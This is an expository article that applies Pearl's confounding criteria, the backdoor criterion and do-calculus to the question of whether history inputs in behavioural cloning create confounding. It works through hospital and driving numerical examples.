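# Do history inputs create confounding in imitation learning? Testing the claim with Pearl's criteria

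## Learning from demonstrations, past inputs and causal graphs

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person driving a car or steering a robot arm by remote control, but it can also be another program. Each recording, called a demonstration, pairs the state at each moment (what the cameras and sensors registered, such as the road ahead, the speed and the colour of the traffic light) with the action the expert took. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes a state as input and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.

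Behavioural cloning is the simplest of these methods, and de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it back to 1964. It treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. A neural network receives each recorded state and outputs an action, and training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the difference between that output and what the expert did. If s and a stand for a recorded state and action, π for a policy and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer, behavioural cloning looks for the π that minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over the demonstrations. The formula doesn't include why the expert acted or what happens after the action.

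A designer can also give the policy the previous state, the previous action, or several seconds of both. These can supply information that the current input lacks. A single photograph, for example, does not show how fast a car is moving. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot searching a room for an object has to keep track of where it has already looked. Past states and actions that a policy receives alongside the current state are called history inputs, and they can cause problems.

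### Predicting the expert and doing the task

There are two ways to score a cloned policy. The easier way is to check how well it predicts the expert's actions in held-out data, which are demonstrations kept out of training. The other is to let the policy act and see whether it does the task. Researchers call the result on-policy or closed-loop performance, because each of the policy's actions helps determine the next state. For example, a driving policy's mistake changes where the car is. In the held-out test, a wrong prediction lowers the score but doesn't affect later states, because the expert's actions produced them all.

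Held-out error can be a poor guide to success on a real robot. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost robot arm and compared their held-out errors with the results of 930 runs on the real arm. The kind with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Its error was lower partly because it was measured over a shorter stretch of future actions than the others. But in 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this failure, because the human demonstrator always moved.

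History inputs can widen the gap between how well a policy does on held-out recordings and how well it drives. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A driver who is braking is almost always still braking a fraction of a second later, so a policy that receives the previous action can match the driver on nearly every frame by repeating it. This works very well on held-out recordings because the previous action was the driver's own and usually a sensible one. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own. If it brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input and leads it to brake again, and the car may sit in the road with nothing in front of it.

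Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) measured a case of this kind in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They cloned the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a trace of the car's own past positions in the input. With the trace, the policy fitted held-out data better but drove worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly its probabilities match the expert's recorded actions, fell from 0.989 to 0.834. However, the average distance between rescues by the game's own driver dropped by 46%, and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49 per 100 metres, with a wide spread between runs.

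The observation is much older than that experiment. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (LeCun, Muller and colleagues, 2006, usually cited under Muller's name) described a half-metre truck that learned to steer around obstacles from a human driver's example. Its network received one pair of camera images at a time and had no memory, although several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out. LeCun and colleagues left those frames out because they reveal the current rate of turn, which is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle because steering changes slowly. They expected that a network with access to successive frames would learn to continue the present turn, and that the robot "would simply turn in circles". They reported no test of this prediction.

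The effect persists despite two decades of better networks. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave a cloned driving policy the car's own velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn, and its closed-loop score on a standard benchmark fell from 61.25 to 54.76. But the effect does not always occur. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), adding past actions raised a robot's average success rate on a set of memory tasks from 60.6% to 68.4%.

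Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues call the past state and action a confounder. Confounding, loosely, means that two things go together partly because something else causes both, so their association differs from the effect of changing one of them. Spencer and colleagues find no confounding when the data include every relevant variable, and they attribute the problem to covariate shift, a change between training and use in how often the various inputs occur. The dispute continued after both papers. In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, described a standing hazard "whether it is called causal confusion or covariate shift". Confounding has an exact definition, however, so we can check the claim that history inputs create it, which requires a causal graph.

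### The driving graph

In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Four variables are enough here: the current state sₜ, the expert's current action aₜ, and the state sₜ₋₁ and action aₜ₋₁ one step earlier. To keep the graph small, we assume that the earlier step is the first in the recording.

The arrows in the causal graph depend on how the expert chooses actions. A Markov expert chooses each action from the current state alone, apart from independent noise such as a slight tremor of the foot. A history-using expert also responds directly to past states or actions.

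| Arrow | Meaning on the road | Markov expert | History-using expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| sₜ₋₁ → aₜ₋₁ | The driver reacted to what was ahead a moment ago | Yes | Yes |
| sₜ₋₁ → sₜ | A car that was moving fast is still moving | Yes | Yes |
| aₜ₋₁ → sₜ | Braking has slowed the car | Yes | Yes |
| sₜ → aₜ | The driver reacts to what is ahead now | Yes | Yes |
| sₜ₋₁ → aₜ | The driver remembers a pedestrian who has since stepped behind a van | No | One or both of these two |
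| aₜ₋₁ → aₜ | The driver tends to stay on the pedal already in use | No | One or both of these two |

The car and driver affect each other, but the graph has no loops because each moment has its own points and every arrow runs forward in time or from a state to the action taken in it. This makes it a directed acyclic graph. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, add that such a graph can be read causally only if it includes every common cause of any two variables in it. Leaving out an arrow or a common cause is therefore a substantial assumption. If the driver could hear a siren that no sensor recorded, and it affected both actions, the four points above would not be enough.

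### Open and blocked paths

The graph shows which variables can carry information about which others. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. For instance, one path from aₜ₋₁ to sₜ is the single arrow between them, and another goes back to sₜ₋₁ and then forward to sₜ. Whether a path carries association depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only moments at which it has the same value.

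In a chain, each variable affects the next. For example, braking slows the car, and the lower speed affects what the driver does next (aₜ₋₁ → sₜ → aₜ). The two ends of a chain are associated through the middle variable, and conditioning on that variable blocks the association. Among moments with exactly the same current state, the last action and the next are therefore no longer associated through this path.

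In a fork, two arrows leave a common cause. Suppose the light turned amber a moment ago, which made the driver brake and led to the light being red now. This is the fork aₜ₋₁ ← sₜ₋₁ → sₜ. It would make past braking and present red lights correlated even if braking had no effect. Conditioning on sₜ₋₁ blocks this path. If the expert uses history, there can be another fork, sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ → aₜ, in which the last action affects both the current state and the next action. Much of the dispute is about this second fork.

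A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads meet. Unlike other variables on a path, it blocks the path unless we condition on it. The current speed is a collider because it depends on both the earlier speed and whether the driver braked (sₜ₋₁ → sₜ ← aₜ₋₁). Suppose the driver brakes on the toss of a coin, so that braking is independent of the earlier speed. The car was doing either 30 or 40 kilometres an hour, and braking takes off 10. If we keep only the moments at which the car is now doing 30, either it was doing 30 and the driver didn't brake, or it was doing 40 and the driver braked. Within this selection, we can infer from the earlier speed whether the driver braked, although neither influenced the other. Selecting on an effect of the collider, such as keeping only the moments at which the driver now presses the throttle, can also create an association, though usually a weaker one.

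These rules combine into one test. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no direct or indirect effects in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are statistically independent among cases with the same values of Z. An open path allows an association but doesn't guarantee one, since the associations along two paths can cancel.

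For the Markov expert, two paths join the last action to the next one: aₜ₋₁ → sₜ → aₜ, and aₜ₋₁ ← sₜ₋₁ → sₜ → aₜ. Conditioning on the current state sₜ blocks both, because sₜ lies on each path and is not a collider on either. Once the whole current state is known, the last action doesn't help predict what this driver does next. If the driver also tends to stay on the same pedal, the arrow aₜ₋₁ → aₜ joins the two actions directly, with no variable in between to condition on.

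### Observing a state and setting it

Conditioning sorts records, while causal claims concern what would happen if someone intervened. To express such claims, Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this theory, introduced the do-operator. The expression do(x) means that something outside the system sets the variable X to the value x. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X, because the usual causes of X no longer decide its value. Everything else stays the same, including the arrows out of X, so *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's word "surgery" for the operation.

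An example from de Haan and colleagues shows how conditioning on a variable differs from intervening on it. A dashboard lamp, one small part of the state, lights when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a lit lamp is a good sign that the driver is braking, since the driver pressed the pedal an instant earlier and is probably still pressing it. If an experimenter wires the lamp to a separate switch and turns it on at random moments, the arrow from the pedal to the lamp is gone, and the driver, who never looked at the lamp, brakes no more often than before. The probability of braking is therefore high given a lit lamp, but only the driver's usual rate given do(lamp lit).

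The same operation applies to the state as a whole. To find P(aₜ | sₜ), the probability of an action given an observed state, an analyst searches the recordings for moments with that state and counts how often the driver took each action. To find P(aₜ | do(sₜ)), an experimenter would need something like a driving simulator that can show the driver a scene regardless of what came before. This intervention removes the arrows from sₜ₋₁ and aₜ₋₁ into sₜ, but keeps the arrow from sₜ to aₜ and any direct arrows from the past to aₜ. For example, a driver who tends to stay on the same pedal will still do so in the simulator.

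Causal inference uses the terms treatment and outcome, which come from questions such as whether a drug cures patients. In the question about history inputs, the treatment is the policy's input, which is the current state, perhaps together with the past, and the outcome is the expert's action. Behavioural cloning estimates how the expert's action varies with the input, so any confounding would be between those two. Engineers care about crashes, but a crash is a result of the policy's action and is not the outcome in this sense. When the policy is driving, the outcome is the action the expert would have taken in its place. A car can therefore drive badly even when the relation between input and expert action is unconfounded, so bad driving alone does not show which of the two camps is right.

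## Two criteria for confounding: comparing interventions and tracing backdoor paths

Pearl's theory has two tests for whether a treatment X and an outcome Y are confounded. The interventional criterion compares two probabilities, and the backdoor criterion uses the arrows of the causal graph. Both are easier to follow in a drug example than in a driving example, because a reader can check the numbers by hand.

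Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same illness, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient's probability of recovery is 0.5 with the drug and 0.3 without it. For a mild patient, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The causal graph has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, and treatment → recovery. The first arrow is there because the doctors prefer to treat the sickest patients. We assume that no other variable affects more than one of these three variables.

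| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups, yet across the whole hospital, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl treats it as a sign of confounding. Confounding does explain the reversal in this hospital, but Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that it does not explain every case.

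### The interventional criterion

According to the interventional criterion, X and Y are unconfounded exactly when

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

for all values x and y. The right-hand side comes from the records: 0.58 for recovery among treated patients and 0.62 among untreated ones. To find the left-hand side, we have to imagine taking the choice away from the doctors and giving the drug to everyone. Of the 500 severe patients 250 would recover, and of the 500 mild ones 450, which makes 700 in 1,000. If nobody received the drug, 150 and 350 would recover, or 500 in 1,000.

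Recovery under intervention is therefore 0.70 with the drug and 0.50 without it. Neither figure matches the records, so treatment and recovery are confounded. In the records, the drug appears to lower recovery by 4 percentage points, but it actually raises recovery by 20.

The definition applies to an ordered pair of treatment and outcome, as *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) specifies in its version of the criterion. Swapping them gives a different comparison, because making a patient recover would not change whether the patient had received the drug. The equality must also hold across the values of the treatment. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) defines confounding bias as present if the two sides differ over some set of treatment values that occurs with positive probability.

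An older formulation compares groups of people. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, start from the untreated patients, whom a researcher uses as a stand-in for what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Confounding is present if the stand-in is wrong. In this hospital it is badly wrong. The treated group contains 400 severe and 100 mild patients, of whom 120 and 70 would have recovered without the drug, a rate of 0.38. The untreated group recovered at a rate of 0.62. The observed difference then splits into an effect and a bias:

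0.58 − 0.62 = (0.58 − 0.38) + (0.38 − 0.62) = 0.20 − 0.24

This definition is close to the interventional criterion, but it concerns one target group and one summary of the outcome, whereas the interventional criterion covers the whole population and the whole distribution of Y. Under this definition, whether a comparison is confounded can depend on the group and the summary chosen. Greenland and colleagues point out that a comparison of five-year survival may be confounded while a comparison of ten-year survival in the same patients is not.

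### The conditional form

The criterion also has a conditional form, which compares only cases that share the value w of some further variable or set of variables W:

P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | x, w)

Let W be severity. Among severe patients who took the drug, the recorded recovery rate is 0.5. Giving the drug to all severe patients would also produce a rate of 0.5, because nothing else in this graph distinguishes the severe patients who received it from those who didn't. The same holds for the other three combinations of severity and treatment. Treatment and recovery are therefore confounded under the unconditional criterion but not under the conditional one.

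The two verdicts are compatible because they are about different comparisons. The recorded rate for all treated patients is an average of the rates for severe and mild patients, weighted by how common each kind is among the treated:

0.58 = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9

An intervention on everyone would weight the rates by the hospital's own proportions, half and half. The unconditional criterion fails because the two averages weight the same rates differently. Holding W at one value removes the need to average, so the discrepancy disappears.

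Conversely, if W is a collider, a treatment and an outcome may pass the unconditional test but fail the conditional one. Calling them "unconfounded" is therefore incomplete without saying which variables, if any, the comparison holds fixed.

The value w on the left-hand side is observed in the world where the intervention takes place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. This makes no difference for severity on admission, which the drug cannot change, but it would matter for a variable the drug affects, such as the patient's temperature the next day. The equality also covers only the cases it conditions on. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) works through a similar graph and finds that the observed and interventional probabilities are equal once the common cause has a known value, but warns against reading the result as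 the effect of the treatment alone. For instance, 0.5 is the correct recovery rate for severe patients, but not the rate the drug would produce across the whole hospital.

### The backdoor criterion

Calculating P(y | do(x)) was easy here because the example specified every mechanism. A researcher usually has records and some knowledge of what affects what, but can't intervene in the hospital. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives a test that needs only the causal graph.

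It concerns backdoor paths, which are paths between X and Y that begin with an arrow into X. The hospital has one: treatment ← severity → recovery. The direct arrow from treatment to recovery is not a backdoor path, since it leaves X, and it carries the effect that the researcher wants to measure. A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the pair (X, Y) if

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, meaning something that X affects directly or indirectly, and
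- Z blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.

Blocking the backdoor paths removes association that would exist even if X had no effect on Y. In the hospital, sicker patients receive the drug more often and recover less often, which would link treatment to poor recovery even if the drug did nothing. "Blocks" has the same meaning as in d-separation, including the rule for colliders, so a researcher has to check whole paths and can't just adjust for every variable that looks like a confounder. In one of Pearl's graphs, one variable blocks several backdoor paths but is a collider on another, so adjusting for it alone opens that path. Also adjusting for either of two other variables blocks the path again, and the researcher can choose whichever is cheaper to measure.

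Z must exclude descendants of the treatment because adjusting for them can hide part of the treatment's effect. Suppose the drug works partly by lowering fever. Comparing only patients who had the same temperature the day after treatment would hide that part of the benefit. Z can therefore include temperature on admission but not temperature after treatment.

Z may also be empty. If every backdoor path already contains a collider, or if there are no backdoor paths, the researcher doesn't need to adjust for anything. A well-run randomised trial is designed to have no backdoor paths. When a coin flip determines who receives the drug, severity no longer affects treatment, so the arrow between them disappears, which removes the backdoor path.

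When Z satisfies the criterion, Pearl proves that the effect of X on Y follows from the adjustment formula, in which the sum runs over all values z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

For the hospital, severity alone qualifies, because it precedes treatment and blocks the one backdoor path. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the drug and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50 without it. These match the figures from imagining the intervention, but the hospital could read every number in this calculation from its own records.

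The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs from the adjustment formula only in its weights, which are P(z | x) instead of P(z). Adjustment replaces the mix of patients who received a treatment with the mix in the whole population.

The formula requires P(y | x, z) for every z that occurs in the population. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, so we couldn't calculate their recovery rate from the records. The problem grows with the number of variables in Z. Greenland and colleagues note that a researcher who divides patients by enough factors will find few groups that contain both treated and untreated people.

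### The rules of do-calculus

Do-calculus connects the two criteria. It is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule permits one kind of change if certain variables are d-separated in a copy of the graph with some arrows removed. In these rules, V stands for any variables that an intervention already holds fixed, and W for any that the researcher has observed. Both can be empty.

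Rule 1 lets us drop the observation z from P(y | do(v), z, w), leaving P(y | do(v), w), if V and W d-separate Z from Y in the graph without the arrows into V. This is the usual result that d-separation implies conditional independence, applied after an intervention on V.

Rule 2 is about exchanging an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(v), do(x), w) = P(y | do(v), x, w)

This holds if V and W together d-separate X from Y in the graph left after deleting every arrow into V and every arrow out of X.

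Rule 3 allows a researcher to drop an intervention. P(y | do(v), do(x), w) equals P(y | do(v), w) if V and W d-separate X from Y after the researcher removes two sets of arrows from the graph. The first set is the arrows into V. The second is the arrows into any variable in X that, once the first set is gone, is not an ancestor of any variable in W. When V and W are empty, the rule reduces to the common-sense point that intervening on X cannot change anything X doesn't affect.

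Rule 2 is the important rule for confounding. Let V be empty. Every path between X and Y begins with an arrow either out of X or into X. Deleting the arrows out of X removes every path that begins with one, including those that carry the effect, and leaves exactly the backdoor paths. The condition therefore requires W to block every backdoor path, as Pearl observes and as *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates for the general case. When W does so, anything we learn about Y from observing x comes through the effects of X, so it makes no difference whether x arose in the usual way or someone set it.

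When V is empty, the equation in Rule 2 is the conditional interventional criterion, P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | x, w). When W is also empty, it is the unconditional criterion, P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). Rule 2 therefore connects both forms to the graph, because if the backdoor paths are blocked, observing x and setting x by intervention give the same distribution over y.

The adjustment formula follows in three steps for any set Z that satisfies the backdoor criterion.

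1. By the ordinary rule for averaging over cases, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).
2. Z blocks every backdoor path, so Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z).
3. Z contains no descendants of X, so Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z).

*Representing Independence Models with Elementary Triplets* (2016) derives the formula in this order. The derivation uses each requirement of the backdoor criterion once. Blocking the backdoor paths makes the rates correct, and excluding descendants of the treatment makes the weights correct. In the hospital example, step 2 replaces the recovery rate severe patients would have if the drug were compulsory with their recorded rate, and step 3 uses the fact that handing out the drug doesn't change how many patients arrived severely ill.

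The rules can also make it possible to calculate some effects when adjustment can't. Pearl considers the possibility that an unrecorded gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Researchers then couldn't block the backdoor path smoking ← gene → cancer by adjustment. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, and researchers have measured the tar, the three rules reduce P(cancer | do(smoking)) to probabilities that appear in the data. The effect of smoking on cancer can then be calculated even though the two are still confounded. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, cites two proofs from 2006 that the rules are complete, which means that if no sequence of them can remove the do-operator from an expression for a causal effect, the graph and the observational data don't determine that effect.

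### When an open path makes no difference

If the graph is right and Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z) for any probability distribution that fits the graph. The two can also be equal by coincidence when a backdoor path is open, so their equality does not prove that Z satisfies the criterion.

In a second hospital, age takes the place of severity. A third of the patients are young, a third middle-aged and a third old, and the doctors treat 20% of the young, 50% of the middle-aged and 80% of the old. Young and old patients both recover with probability 0.6 if they receive the drug and 0.4 if they don't. For the middle-aged, the figures are 0.9 and 0.7. The path treatment ← age → recovery is open, because age affects both treatment and recovery and nobody has adjusted for it. Treated patients are older on average than untreated ones, but the middle-aged make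 up a third of both groups, and young and old patients recover at the same rates. In the records, the recovery rate is therefore 0.70 with the drug and 0.50 without it, the same as under intervention. The interventional criterion is satisfied even though the empty set fails the backdoor criterion.

This agreement depends on a numerical coincidence. If the doctors treated 90% of the old patients, the recorded rates would become about 0.694 and 0.507, while the rates under intervention would stay at 0.70 and 0.50. In *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility*, Pearl (2013) reserves the word "stable" for an absence of confounding that does not depend on such coincidences, as when the backdoor paths are blocked.

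*Front-door Reducibility* (2025) includes a lemma that the graphical conditions of do-calculus are necessary for an equality to hold in every model compatible with the graph. An open path therefore guarantees that the equality fails in some model, but not necessarily in the one that describes a given hospital. The equality can still hold there if effects cancel exactly, though exact cancellation is rare in at least one well-studied setting, models in which every effect is linear. For these models, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports a theorem about the related case of effects that cancel and so hide a dependence between two variables. The parameter values that produce such a cancellation form a set of measure zero, so a continuous random draw of the parameters has zero probability of landing on one. Such values are still possible, and the parameters of a system that someone designed or tuned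 are not drawn at random.

In a milder kind of cancellation, the errors cancel only in a summary of the results. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the Definition of a Confounder*, construct a case in which the probability of the outcome under intervention is 0.3 with treatment and 0.2 without it, while the observed figures are 0.4 and 0.3. Both observed figures are too high by the same amount, so a researcher who wanted only the difference would get the right answer, 0.1, without adjusting. Treatment and outcome are still confounded under the interventional criterion, because each observed probability is wrong.

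The backdoor criterion is therefore sufficient for the absence of confounding, but not strictly necessary. If the graph is right and every backdoor path is blocked, there is no confounding. If a path is open, we should expect confounding, but confirming it requires either the actual probabilities or an experiment. If an experiment finds that P(y | do(x)) differs from P(y | x), the true graph must contain an open backdoor path.

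### Confounding and confounders

Both criteria apply to a pair of variables, and neither uses the term "confounder". Confounding is a property of the relation between a treatment and an outcome. Greenland and colleagues define confounding first, then define a confounder as a third variable responsible for it. A variable can be responsible only if it can affect the outcome within the treatment groups and its distribution differs between them. Greenland and colleagues add that these two conditions are not enough when the variable has more than two levels. For example, age in the second hospital has three levels and meets both conditions without causing any confounding.

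Textbooks long defined a confounder mainly by association, as a variable that is associated with the treatment, is associated with the outcome among people who had the same treatment, and is not a result of the treatment. The third condition is needed because, as Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics*, any variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome, such as the fever that the drug lowers, is associated with both but does not confound them. But this condition goes beyond association, since correlations alone don't determine which variables are results of others.

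The repaired definition still fails. Suppose that insured patients are more likely to receive the drug and more likely to have had a scan last year, and that patients with an inherited weakness are more likely to have had a scan and less likely to recover. The scan itself affects nothing. It meets all three parts of the definition because it came before the drug and is associated with treatment through insurance and with recovery through the weakness. But the only backdoor path, treatment ← insurance → scan ← weakness → recovery, is already blocked because the scan is a collider. Controlling for the scan opens this path and introduces bias. VanderWeele and Shpitser use a graph of this shape to reject the associational definition.

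Three-part definitions are still in use. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) defines a confounder as a cause of the outcome that is associated with the treatment but not caused by the treatment. This definition excludes the scan, because the scan does not cause the outcome. The paper adds that confounders make P(y | do(x)) differ from P(y | x). This is usually true, but age in the second hospital is an exception.

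VanderWeele and Shpitser looked for a definition of "confounder" that fits how researchers use the word. They proposed that controlling for all the confounders should be enough to remove confounding, and that each confounder should help to remove or reduce bias in at least some analysis. Of six candidate definitions from the literature, only one has both properties. It defines a confounder as a variable that is not affected by the treatment and belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of variables is sufficient if conditioning on all of them removes confounding, meaning that among people with the same values of those variables, how a person would respond to a treatment is independent of which treatment the person received. This independence implies the conditional interventional criterion. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its members makes it insufficient.

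The words "at least one" are needed because different sets can block the same backdoor paths. Suppose the doctors in the first hospital never judge severity directly and decide only from a symptom score on the patient's chart. The backdoor path becomes treatment ← score ← severity → recovery, and conditioning on either the score or severity blocks it. Each forms a minimal sufficient set by itself, so both are confounders, although the score has no direct effect on recovery. If a confounder had to belong to every minimal sufficient set, neither variable would qualify, even though confounding would still be present.

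A looser definition, which calls a variable a confounder whenever it blocks some backdoor path, fails as well. If severity also affects the doctors' decisions directly, the score still blocks the path that runs through it, but severity → treatment leaves another path open, and anyone who adjusts for severity doesn't need the score. In a numerical example with this structure, VanderWeele and Shpitser find a true effect of 0.25 and an unadjusted estimate of 0.266. Adjusting only for the equivalent of the score gives 0.269, which makes the bias slightly worse. Other variables can reduce bias without ever being needed to eliminate it, usually because they are imperfect stand-ins for a real confounder. VanderWeele and Shpitser call these surrogate confounders.

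None of these definitions depends on whether anyone has recorded the variable. The first hospital recorded severity on every chart, yet the comparison of 0.58 with 0.62 was still misleading. Measuring a common cause makes it possible to adjust for it, but it remains a confounder until the analysis does so. Researchers sometimes say "no unmeasured confounding" when they mean that the recorded variables would be sufficient if someone conditioned on them. It is easy to shorten this to "no confounding", which is a different claim.

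Adjustment changes whether treatment and recovery are confounded, but it doesn't change the causal graph. After a researcher divides the patients by severity, severity still affects treatment and recovery, but within each group the two are unconfounded. VanderWeele and Shpitser therefore also define a confounder relative to the other variables the researcher conditions on, so the same variable can be a confounder in one analysis and not in another. In the version of the hospital where the doctors rely only on the score, the score is a confounder if the researcher conditions on nothing, but not if the researcher conditions on severity. For a cloned policy, the list of inputs determines what is conditioned on, because the policy learns how the expert acts among moments that share the same values of all its inputs.

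## Applying the criteria when every past state and action is observed

For a cloned policy, the two criteria combine into a test with four steps.

1. Name the treatment, the outcome and the variables that the comparison holds fixed.
2. Draw the causal graph, with every common cause in it.
3. List the backdoor paths from the treatment to the outcome.
4. Check Rule 2. Delete the arrows out of the treatment, then see whether the variables held fixed d-separate it from the outcome.

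If Pearl's criteria hold, the recorded probabilities equal the interventional ones. If they don't, we should expect confounding, and we can confirm it by calculating both sets of probabilities when we know the numbers. In all the cases below, the recordings contain every state and action, and no unrecorded variable affects more than one of them.

The first step needs the most care. The outcome is always the expert's current action, aₜ. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) asks how that action would change if someone set the current state to a chosen value. This makes sₜ the treatment, which suits a policy that sees only the current state. A policy with history has further inputs, which we can call z, and there are two ways to include them:

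P(aₜ | do(sₜ), z) = P(aₜ | sₜ, z)

P(aₜ | do(sₜ, z)) = P(aₜ | sₜ, z)

In the first comparison, the driver has actually driven up to this moment, and the experimenter then uses a simulator to switch to a chosen scene. In the second, the experimenter also chooses the earlier scene and the earlier pedal position, so all the inputs form one joint treatment and step 4 deletes the arrows out of all of them. The joint comparison is the safer test of a policy because a badly chosen list of inputs can pass the first comparison and fail the joint one, as happens below with a short memory window and with a late sensor reading.

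### A Markov expert

Suppose the driver decides from the current state sₜ alone, and the policy also takes only sₜ as input. The treatment is then sₜ, and the adjustment set is empty.

In the four-variable graph, the only arrow that touches aₜ comes from sₜ. Every path to aₜ therefore arrives through sₜ. A backdoor path would have to leave sₜ towards the past and then come back through sₜ to reach aₜ, but a path can't visit the same variable twice. There are no backdoor paths. Deleting the arrow sₜ → aₜ leaves aₜ with no arrows at all, so Rule 2 applies without any adjustment:

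P(aₜ | do(sₜ)) = P(aₜ | sₜ)

This holds however strongly the last state and action influence the treatment, because they affect the outcome only through it.

Pearl derives the same equality without a graph. The derivation assumes that the driver's action depends only on the state and on noise that is independent of the state. The action is then aₜ = f(sₜ, e), where f is the driver's rule and e is the noise. The action is f(s, e) both when an experimenter sets the state to s and at the recorded moments with state s. Because the noise is independent of the state, it has the same distribution in both cases, so each action has the same probability in both.

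Few human demonstrators satisfy the first assumption. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls human experts "inevitably non-Markovian" because they draw on earlier observations and actions even when they try not to. A computer program can satisfy the assumption by design. De Haan and colleagues generated the demonstrations for their benchmark tasks with programs trained by reinforcement learning, which are Markov experts if their only input is the current state.

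### A history-using expert

Responding directly to the past is not necessarily bad. Spencer and colleagues note that dependence on past actions is often essential for smooth control and for hysteresis, the tendency to stay in the current mode until there is a clear reason to change. Without hysteresis, a driver might switch rapidly between brake and throttle when the decision is close.

For such a driver, the graph also contains the arrow aₜ₋₁ → aₜ, the arrow sₜ₋₁ → aₜ, or both. Each arrow creates paths from the current state back into the past and then forward to the action.

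| Besides the current state, the expert responds directly to | Backdoor paths from sₜ to aₜ | History inputs that block them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None needed |
| The last action | sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ → aₜ and sₜ ← sₜ₋₁ → aₜ₋₁ → aₜ | aₜ₋₁ |
| The last state | sₜ ← sₜ₋₁ → aₜ and sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ ← sₜ₋₁ → aₜ | sₜ₋₁ |
| Both | All four of these paths | aₜ₋₁ and sₜ₋₁ |

None of these paths contains a collider, so all of them are open if the policy's input is only the current state. Adding the right history to the input blocks them. Both past variables come before the treatment, sₜ, so neither is its descendant, and the backdoor criterion allows conditioning on them.

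A policy that receives only part of the history can still have an open backdoor path. If the driver remembers a pedestrian from the previous scene, giving the policy only the last action leaves sₜ ← sₜ₋₁ → aₜ open. Giving it only the last scene leaves sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ → aₜ open if the driver tends to stay on the same pedal.

### The speed example

The following example puts numbers on the path through the last action. It reduces the state to the car's speed, slow or fast, and leaves out the earlier state. The last action was "brake" half the time. The car is slow with probability 0.8 if the driver braked and 0.2 if not. The driver's probability of braking now depends on both the speed and the last action. In 1,000 recorded moments, we would expect these counts:

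| Speed now | Last action | Moments | Driver brakes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Brake | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Slow | Not brake | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Fast | Brake | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Fast | Not brake | 400 | 160 (40%) |

Whatever the last action was, this driver is 30 percentage points more likely to brake when the car is fast than when it is slow. But in total, the driver braked in 250 of the 500 slow moments and 250 of the 500 fast ones, so a policy given only the speed would learn to brake with probability 0.50 at either speed.

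If an experimenter sets the speed, the last action is still "brake" half the time, because a change to the present can't alter the past. The adjustment formula gives

P(brake | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

P(brake | do(fast)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Speed and braking are therefore confounded for this policy. Slow moments mostly follow braking, and this driver tends to keep braking, which raises the recorded braking rate at low speed from 0.35 to 0.50. The same habit lowers the rate at high speed from 0.65 to 0.50.

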